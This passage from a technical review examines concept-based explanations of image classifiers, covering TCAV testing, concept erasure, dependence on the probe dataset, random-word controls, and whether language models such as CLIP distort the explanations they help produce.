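The last word within its limit is "harness", so the procedure accepts "harness" and every word above it, including "sled". A Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of words, would accept only "snow".

Testing a long list takes a lot of computation. With 2,548 words, the first limit is about 0.00002, and 1,000 random CAVs can't measure a p-value that small. A p-value of 0.001 would pass only if at least 51 words had p-values that low. Janik and Sankaran add that each candidate needs its own random comparisons, because reusing them violates the independence that the guarantee requires.

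Their alternative, the local false discovery rate, needs less computation. It uses the candidates' own results to estimate what results irrelevant directions would give. They apply it to the standard deviation of the sensitivities, because the TCAV score is not useful for directions whose sensitivities are all positive. In a simulation with three classes, the method picked out directions that matched the boundaries between the classes. But the method assumes that most candidates are irrelevant. This is reasonable for the random directions they tested, but less so for words that an alignment has already selected for their closeness to the images.

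A simpler solution is to test fewer words. The analyst can use half the photographs to choose perhaps 20 candidates and the other half to test them. A short list is also easier to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to find concepts in pictures and then predict a network's output. The workers recognised 72% of the concepts present when they had eight to check, but only 57% when they had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

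### Removing and adding concepts

The TCAV score describes the effect of a tiny step. To find out whether a prediction needs the concept, the analyst can remove the concept from the activation and let the network finish its calculation. The simplest method subtracts the part of the activation z that lies along the CAV:

r = z − (z · v)v

In the beach example, removing the beach direction changes the activation from (5, 1) to (2, −2). Suppose the "seashore" score is the sum of the two numbers and the "desert" score is the first minus the second. The removal lowers the "seashore" score from 6 to 0 and leaves the "desert" score at 4, so the prediction changes from "seashore" to "desert". The original prediction therefore depended on the beach direction.

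This subtraction may remove too much. The counter-images in the example had sums of 2 or 3, but the altered activation has a sum of 0, unlike any of the photographs. The network's response to this activation may not show how it treats real pictures. A smaller change moves the activation only to the counter-images' average sum, 2.7. "Desert" still scores higher, 4 to 2.7, so the conclusion is the same in this case.

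Removing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a network recognises a ship if it detects either a harbour or the sea. In a photograph with both, removing either one changes nothing, and an analyst might conclude that neither matters. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that is sufficient: the prediction survives if the analyst keeps these concepts and erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. For the ship, the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea}, and the contrastive explanation is {harbour, sea}. ("Smallest" means that no concept can be left out, so a photograph can have several such sets.)

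Their method linearly maps the target classifier's activation into CLIP's space, erases concepts there, maps the result back and runs the rest of the classifier. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts, too many to test every combination. The researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so one run of the network is enough to check each set of concepts. They report evidence for this assumption, but a concept that counts against a class would violate it.

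They tested CLIP and two older kinds of network on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. For most of the behaviours they studied, such as correctly classifying cats or mistaking lakes for pastures, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images. Sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than larger sets. But the number of explanations depended heavily on the search procedure. With one way of erasing concepts, correctly classified images of cars had an average of 3.5, 8 or 1,602 contrastive explanations each, depending on the search.

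Some of the common explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops. The classifier may use a pattern that lies near these words in CLIP's space, or the words' directions may be wrong. For VGG19, which had the most implausible explanations, Canizales and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the mapping to CLIP rather than the network.

Two controls would help separate these possibilities. The first is to send an activation through the whole procedure without erasing anything. One of the three erasure methods often changed VGG19's predictions even then, so the researchers dropped it for that network. The second is to erase random directions and count how often the prediction changes. If it changes as often as when "fairy" is erased, "fairy" doesn't help explain the prediction.

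Erasure can also be incomplete, because the activation may contain information about snow in more than one direction. LEACE, another of the three methods, uses labelled examples to change the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. After a simpler erasure, the analyst can train a new CAV on the altered activations. If the new CAV still detects snow, an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the classifier ignores snow.

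Adding a concept, as Murphy and Brostow did, shows only that a classifier can respond to it, so removing the concept from an ordinary photograph is a better test of whether the classifier relied on it there.

The most direct intervention is to edit the photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using a generative model to make pictures with and without the concept. For example, the analyst could replace the snow behind a husky with grass and check whether the "husky" score falls. This test requires neither a CAV nor a word vector, so it can check both independently. The edit must leave the dog and the lighting unchanged, or the cause of any difference in the score will be unclear.

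### Results that depend on the images

The tests of presence and dependence both use CAVs, and a CAV depends on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each part. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

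Two such CAVs can lead to opposite conclusions. If one points along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), and the gradient for a photograph is (1, −1), the first gives a sensitivity of 1 and the second gives −1. Both may detect the concept in their own collections, but through different clues that accompany it.

Other methods had the same problem. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the probe dataset. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A third method explained the class "hockey arena" by concepts like "grandstand" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, and by "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. This may be partly because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data.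 Few labelled datasets exist, so the analyst may have to label some of the training images, or at least repeat the test on a second dataset.

The random counter-images cause further variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random images.

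The TCAV score often doesn't become more stable in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline photographs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose sensitivity is clearly positive for 70 of 100 photographs, clearly negative for 10, and borderline for 20. A slight change in the CAV can change the sign of the borderline ones, so the score can vary between 0.70 and 0.90 no matter how precise the CAV becomes.

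Their remedy is to divide the random images among several runs and average the scores. With 2,000 random images, for example, 20 runs of 100 would give a more stable score than one run of 2,000. When the CAV itself needs to be stable, such as for erasing a concept, they recommend using as many random images as possible in one run and computing the CAV as a difference of means, which is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. In the beach example, the averages are (3.3, 3.3) and (1.3, 1.3), so the difference is (2, 2), which has the same direction as the original CAV.

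The concept images can also be corrupted, by accident or on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge show that small changes to these images can make an irrelevant concept look important or hide a relevant one, and that random noise also shifts the scores. Analysts should therefore know where their concept images come from and repeat important tests with images from another source.

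### Random words as a control

Researchers often defend a set of concepts by building a concept bottleneck model on it and reporting high accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this argument by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law. The models still correctly classified more than 85% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) had already used random words to describe classes to CLIP.

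This happens for the same reason as in the earlier example of random directions named "wings" and "fur". One matrix produces the concept scores and another turns them into class scores. Together they act as a single matrix, and training can make it a good classifier almost regardless of which words are chosen as concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise found that learned concept scores were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random projections.

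Limiting each prediction to a few concepts does not always help. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives examples from the VLG-CBM method in which one or two random phrases were enough for a correct prediction. When VLG-CBM labels its training images, it looks for each phrase only in images of the class the phrase belongs to, so the labels reveal the class even if the phrase is meaningless. Looking for every phrase in every image removes this clue.

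Tapli and colleagues propose two repairs. They add a nonlinear step before the concept scores, so that the matrices no longer merge into one, and report that accuracy then reflects the relevance of the concepts. They also measure relevance before training. For each image, they convert the concept scores into shares p that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy:

H = −sum of p × log p

A low entropy means a few concepts account for most of the total. With three concepts, shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while equal shares have 1.10. Relevant concepts should produce more uneven shares than random strings. But comparing entropies is still a test of fit, because it uses an image–text model's scores rather than the target classifier's predictions. The nonlinear step doesn't rule out meaningless words either, because a large enough set of their scores can still carry information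 about the class.

Concept discovery should include random words from the start. If an analyst runs the same tests on 20 proposed words and 20 random ones, and similar numbers pass, either the tests are too lenient or the proposed words are no better than chance.

### A checklist for one candidate word

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort, and an analyst can stop at the first clear failure. They use "snow" and "husky" as the example.

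1. Show people the photographs behind the proposal, together with similar photographs that lack snow. If they can't match the word to the right ones, the word vector has the wrong meaning or the photographs don't show snow. This says nothing about whether the classifier uses snow.
2. Collect varied pictures of snow, train a CAV and measure its accuracy on held-out pictures. If it is low even with more pictures and at other layers, the network probably has no single direction for snow, and the CAV-based tests below won't be reliable.
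3. Repeat step 2 on an untrained copy of the network. If the accuracy is about the same, the CAV may be detecting something as simple as brightness, and its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned the concept.
4. Calculate the TCAV score over several runs with different random images, and then with concept images from a second source. If the score moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, it reflects the choice of images more than the classifier.
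5. Compare the score with those of random CAVs and correct for the number of words tested. If "snow" does not stand out, there is no good evidence that the "husky" score depends on it. The classifier may still use snow in a few photographs.
6. Erase snow from the activations of husky photographs, and erase random directions for comparison. If the predictions survive, the classifier doesn't need snow by itself. Erase it together with related concepts, such as "sled", before rejecting it.
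7. Replace the snow in some of the photographs with another background. If the "husky" score hardly changes although "snow" passed the earlier steps, the CAV probably represents something that usually accompanies snow, and the word is the wrong name for it.

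## Whether an opaque language model undermines the explanation

Critics can object that word-based concept discovery explains one opaque model with another. Even if "snow" passes every test in the checklist, the word still came from a language model, and language models are often as hard to interpret as the classifier.

### The regress objection

Concept discovery gives people words for what a classifier detects, but a language model selects those words, and nobody has explained how. If the language model has no word for something the classifier detects, the explanation will leave it out. If it places two words close together because people often write about them together, the explanation may include one where only the other belongs. To find such errors, someone would have to explain the language model, perhaps using another model, which would raise the same problem.

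These errors are also hard to notice. Readers know that they don't understand a list of 2,048 activation numbers, but if they see "snow, sled, harness" next to a picture of a husky, they will probably feel that they understand the classifier, even if it uses none of these things.

### Biases inherited from text

In the landscape study, word associations learned from text affected the explanation of the photographs. GloVe placed "bush" among American politicians, so the alignment also gave the photographs scores for political words. Arendsen and colleagues report a correlation with scenicness of −0.39 for "democrats" and −0.33 for "republicans". Nobody would believe that American political parties affect the beauty of British landscapes, but a more plausible spurious association could easily go unnoticed.

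Word vectors also encode associations about people. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) rewrites ordinary word vectors as weighted sums of other words' vectors. The largest term for the surname "Coulson" was "hacking", presumably because of news about the British phone-hacking scandal, though everyone called Coulson shares that vector. The vectors also encode gender, since the difference between "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between "king" and "queen".

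This matters most when an analyst is looking for social bias in a classifier, as Yang and colleagues did with photographs of men and women. If the text used to train the word vectors mentions nurses mostly alongside "she", the vectors for "nurse" and "woman" will be close, and an explainer may produce "woman" for a photograph of a male nurse. The analyst could then conclude that the classifier confuses nurses with women, even though the association comes from the word vectors. If the classifier does confuse the two, the analyst may instead blame the word vectors and dismiss a real finding.

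### Explanations that reflect CLIP

CLIP learned from captions, so its biases reflect what people write about pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP tended to name an early-layer concept "insects" when "green" was more plausible. People who caption a photograph of a beetle on a leaf are more likely to mention the beetle than the colour green. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports a related bias towards concrete words over abstract ones. An analyst who uses CLIP to name a classifier's concepts may therefore find too many objects and too few colours, and wrongly attribute this imbalance to the classifier.

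The names also depend on the naming method. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to the same ImageNet ResNet-50, repeating each method on 100 resampled sets of images. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied names and sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, but it also produced abstract names such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to connect to anything a photograph classifier would detect. This happens partly because CLIP-Dissect always returns the best word on its list, even if none fits. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) therefore names a neuron only if the best word reaches a minimum similarity.

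CLIP can also give high scores to concepts that a picture only suggests. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) deals with this by grouping concepts whose scores rise and fall together and showing each group as a word cloud. This doesn't stop CLIP from confusing concepts, but it lets users see which ones it confuses.

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) measures how often a phrase that CLIP ranks highly fails to support the classifier's prediction. For each prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues collected 130 candidate phrases, 100 from a language model given the class name and 30 from a model also given the photograph. They used Moayeri and colleagues' linear projection into CLIP's space to find the direction in the classifier's activations that brings the photograph closer to each phrase. They then calculated whether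 a small step in that direction would raise or lower the predicted class's score. The table shows how often the step would lower the score for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Target classifier | Random phrase | Closest phrase in CLIP's space | Phrase with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 2.3% |
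| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 4.2% |

The closest phrase therefore worked against the prediction in 35% to 49% of cases. In one example, a classifier had labelled a jay as a "little blue heron". The closest phrase was "bird in motion", which could describe many birds, and the phrase with the largest effect was "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the second phrase plausibly explains the error. (The low figures in the last column are no surprise, because the researchers selected those phrases with the same measure they used for grading.)

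A similar complaint applies to networks trained to write explanations. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) calls them unfaithful and closer to image captioning, citing a text generator trained on captioned images.

### Changing the classifier and keeping the words

If explanations came entirely from the language model, they would stay the same when the target classifier changed. *TextCAVs* (2024) provides a test of this with chest X-rays. The method ranks sentences by how much a small step towards each one raises a class score. The paper compares a classifier trained on the standard dataset with one trained on a biased version. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, 13 of the top 50 sentences for the standard classifier mentioned support devices such as tubes, compared with 44 of the top 50 for the biased classifier.

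Both rankings used the same method, so the difference must come mainly from the classifiers. Such explanations therefore contain more than the language model's own associations. The 13 sentences are harder to interpret. One mentions both a catheter and atelectasis, so it may rank highly because of the device, the disease or both.

*TextCAM* (2025) uses a stricter test, with computer-drawn pictures of red or blue cubes and balls. One classifier output depends on shape and another on colour. For a picture of a red ball, the correct word is "ball" for the first output and "red" for the second. A method that only captions the picture would give the same words for both. An analyst could run this test before trusting a method on photographs, where the correct answer is unknown. But success with six simple words wouldn't show that the method can tell "whiskers" from "pointy ears".

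### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for avoiding the problem in important decisions by building models that people can understand directly, instead of adding a second model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation is also flawed, "we must troubleshoot two models rather than one". Word-based discovery can require troubleshooting more than two, because the mapping between the classifier and the language model may also be wrong.

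Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are.

This argument works against an explanation that claims to reproduce the whole classifier, but less well against a limited claim about it. For example, a report that replacing snow with grass lowered the "husky" score in 80 of 100 photographs leaves out almost everything about the classifier, but it can still be exactly true. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such explanations, but also restates a stronger version of the criticism, that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. This version goes too far, because experiments on the classifier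 can show whether a particular claim is right.

Rudin also argues that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, which is more damaging to concept discovery. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the simple model could imitate COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations.

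A high correlation between "snow" and the "husky" score doesn't show that the classifier uses snow, since it may recognise the dogs by their faces. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name is accurate for a ranking of words by correlation, but too weak if the score still rises and falls with the snow when an analyst changes only the snow and leaves the dog alone.

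How practical Rudin's alternative is depends on the data. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Pixels don't have clear meanings like these, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. One way to make an image model interpretable is a semantic bottleneck, which is similar to a concept bottleneck. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to recognise attributes that people can name and use them as an intermediate step. *Interpretable scenicness from Sentinel 2 imagery* (2020) predicts landscape beauty from satellite images through land-cover classes and performs comparably to an unconstrained model. *FaCT* (2025) builds concepts into the network's computation, measures each one's contribution to the output, and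 remains competitive on ImageNet.

These results weaken the case for choosing an opaque classifier. But the "snow" label in a bottleneck model can also be wrong, and a model trained on CLIP's labels inherits CLIP's errors. Building a new classifier also doesn't explain the old one, so a regulator investigating why a company's existing system made certain decisions still needs evidence about that system.

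### Proposing and testing

The main reply to the regress objection is that a source of suggestions doesn't need to be transparent if each suggestion is tested independently. A scientist can test a hypothesis that came from a dream, because the experiment doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from. Arendsen and colleagues take a similar view of their method. They call the new words "hints" and advise inspecting them carefully before adding them to a dataset.

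An analyst can reject a wrong word without knowing why the embedding proposed it. Suppose GloVe proposes "nets" and "profits" to explain the class "volleyball" (the numbers in this example are invented). The analyst chooses test pictures by hand, using sports nets for the first word and coins and price charts for the second. The TCAV score is 0.85 for "nets" and 0.55 for "profits", while most random CAVs score between 0.3 and 0.7. Editing the net out of 50 volleyball photographs lowers the class score in 44 of them, whereas editing out an equally large piece of background lowers it in 12. The analyst therefore keeps "nets" and rejects "profits".

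The reply fails if the test relies on the same language model as the proposal. Language-Anchored Decomposition, which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, introduced, shows how this can happen even in a careful method:

1. A language model proposes 25 phrases for a class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for "cat". Filters remove unsuitable ones.
2. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid over a photograph and records CLIP's score for each phrase. This gives a map of where CLIP locates the concept.
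3. The program finds one activation vector for each phrase, so that the maps multiplied by these vectors come as close as possible to the classifier's real activations.
4. For a new photograph, the program uses the learned vectors to calculate each concept's strength from the classifier's activations, without consulting CLIP again.

In matrix form, step 3 is A ≈ SWᵀ, where A contains the activations at each location, S contains CLIP's maps, and W contains the vectors to be learned.

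Akash and colleagues then remove the most important concepts and measure how much the classifier's performance falls. On 500 ImageNet classes, their deletion score was 0.902 (higher is better). It fell to 0.507 when the program learned its own maps instead of using CLIP's. An earlier method, FACE, scored 0.939, but its concepts have no names. They also found that the concept scores mostly reflected CLIP before step 3 and changed considerably afterwards. They conclude that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts survive.

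A deletion test can give good evidence that the learned vectors matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show that their names are right. Suppose each location has an activation of two numbers, one for eyes and one for whiskers. A cat's eyes give (4, 0), its muzzle gives (0, 4), and the "cat" score is the sum of the first numbers. If CLIP wrongly places "whiskers" at the eyes, the program will learn the vector (4, 0) and name it "whiskers". Deleting this concept lowers the "cat" score from 4 to 0, so "whiskers" appears to be essential. But editing the real whiskers out of the photograph leaves the score at 4, which shows that the name is wrong. The deletion test misses this error because it removes the vector learned from CLIP's wrong location.

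Yamauchi and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, because it uses CLIP to decide which direction in the activations corresponds to a phrase. Their wetland example is more convincing because people can check it against the heron photographs. An explanation can also depend on such a model in less obvious ways. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder, so the test pictures they produce may share its misunderstandings, and a search engine may return pictures of fishing nets for "net".

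One remedy is to replace part of the language component, such as the source of its labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a neuron-naming method that can learn from either a dataset's class labels or labels produced by the vision-language model SigLIP. If both versions give a neuron the same name, a bias in SigLIP is less likely to explain that name.

Testing also can't recover a concept that the language model never proposed. Suppose the model proposes "ball", "hoop", "court" and "scoreboard" for the class "basketball", which the classifier scores 10 points above the next-highest class in the original photographs. Editing out any one of the four lowers this lead a little, so all four pass, and editing out all of them lowers it to 7. If the players' jerseys account for most of the remaining lead, the tests will suggest that something is missing but won't identify the jerseys. Ghorbani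 and colleagues found the jerseys by grouping pieces of images, which didn't require a word for them.

Longer lists reduce this problem. When Akash and colleagues increased the number of phrases per class from 10 to 100, the deletion score rose from 0.860 to 0.956. The shorter lists probably missed some of what the classifier uses, although more vectors also give the program more freedom to fit the activations. Even with a list of 130 phrases, Yamauchi and colleagues found a few cases in which their best phrase lowered the class score, which they attribute to gaps in the list.

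### Degrees of opacity

The objection also matters more for some language models than for others. With GloVe, an analyst who doubts the link between "net" and "profits" can count how often the words share neighbours, and can also remove the financial articles from the training text, retrain the vectors and see whether "profits" moves away from "net". This tests where the association came from, and it requires only the text and modest computing.

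Few people could do the same with a large language model, because retraining one is extremely expensive. The analyst can ask the model why it proposed "profits", but the answer is also generated text and may not describe the real cause. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that such self-explanations are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

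However, GloVe's mistake about "bush" damaged the alignment even though it is easy to explain from the text. CLIP is more opaque, but it can accept the phrase "a volleyball net", which avoids the financial meaning of "net". The more opaque model may therefore be better for proposing words. Traceability matters more when an analyst can't test a word directly, for instance because nobody has suitable pictures.

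### Making word vectors readable

Some researchers have tried to make the language side easier to understand. Templeton chose 3,000 ordinary words as building blocks and approximated every other word's vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. If v is the original vector, bᵢ are the building blocks and wᵢ are their weights, the program minimises

|v − Σ wᵢbᵢ|² + α Σ |wᵢ|

The first term keeps the sum close to the original vector, and the second favours using few words. A larger α gives shorter sums. Templeton handles grammar separately, with 11 vectors for properties such as "noun" and "plural". At the main setting, a word has about 20 non-zero weights. Without the grammatical terms, the sum for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.30 × fossil + 0.13 × wood.

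To test readability, Templeton showed people five words, four of which scored highly on the same dimension, and asked them to find the odd one out. The table compares the results with those for the original vectors and also includes results from three tests of usefulness.

| Test | Original vectors | Sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd word out | 31% | 80% (84% with the dimension's name) |
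| Completing analogies | 88% | 20% |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Classifying questions by type | 84.2% | 84.0% |

Using sparse vectors hardly harmed classification but made analogies much worse. Concept discovery is more like the analogy test, because both find the nearest word by cosine similarity, which Templeton says is noisy for sparse vectors. An analyst could search with the original vectors and use the sparse ones only to inspect the results. For example, a large weight on "hacking" in the sparse vector for "Coulson" would be a useful warning about that word.

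The names of the dimensions can still mislead. One dimension called "shall" represented a formal, old-fashioned tone, with top words such as "henceforth" and "herein". The sparse version makes associations between words visible, but its building blocks are still ordinary word vectors, so a reader learns that "carbon" is mostly "nitrogen" but not what the vector for "nitrogen" contains.

A knowledge graph is easier for a person to check than a language model, because it stores explicit statements, such as that a chair is a kind of furniture. *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation* (Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke) describes a small network trained to turn word vectors into 637 concepts from one such graph. Its output for "listening" included "sound" and "song", and it suppressed some unrelated concepts that cosine similarity had ranked highly. But only 43%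 of the concepts it assigned to test words were correct, and it found only 16% of the correct ones. It did well on "province" and failed completely on "location", perhaps because "location" is a vaguer concept.

People can read the knowledge graph but not the network that connects it to the word vectors. Building word vectors directly from hand-made resources avoids the network, but such vectors were among those that agreed least with image features in the 2 vs. 2 tests. Knowledge graphs are probably more useful for checking a short list of words than for interpreting a whole vector space.

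### Reliability of model-written descriptions

Most evidence on the reliability of model-written descriptions comes from attempts to explain other language models. Feldhus and Kopf's survey covers an experiment in which GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and described what they had in common. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect.

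The low scores don't show that all the other descriptions were bad. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description would fit them, and GPT-4 may also have predicted badly from good descriptions. Both models are now old, but Feldhus and Kopf's objection that the test relies on "another opaque LLM" would also apply to better ones. A high score may reflect that model's skill at recognising patterns instead of the quality of the description.

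The survey also reports that descriptions are often too broad and vary with the prompt and the model used to write them. Feldhus and Kopf recommend studying biases in the describing models, such as whether they produce simple categories, like names of cities, more readily than relations between things. In their view, the most rigorous tests change part of the network and check whether its output changes as the description predicts.

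In Yamauchi and colleagues' results, a step towards a random phrase lowered the class score in 62% to 86% of cases, even though language models had written all 130 phrases to be relevant to the predicted class. Part of the reason may be that the photograph is already a strong example of its class, so most changes to its activation lower the score. The figures still show that a sensible description of a class is a poor guide to what will raise a classifier's score for it.

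Agreement between methods is another possible sign of reliability. *LINE* reports that its descriptions for an ImageNet classifier closely matched those of another method, DEXTER, for classes without a known bias. In these classes, the important features belong to the object itself, so both methods could produce similar phrases by describing the object. Agreement would be more informative for a class that the network recognises by its background, because the correct description is then harder to guess from the class name.

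Even a measured drop in score can be misleading. Ozdemir and colleagues check the explanations that their method, EZPC, gives for CLIP by removing the concepts that contribute most to a class score and recording how far the score falls. But EZPC calculates that score by adding up the contributions. If "feathers" contributes 0.3 and "beak" 0.2 to a total of 0.9, removing both leaves 0.4, whatever the two concepts are called. The check therefore confirms how EZPC calculates its score. To find out whether CLIP depends on the feathers, someone would have to change them in the photograph and run CLIP again.
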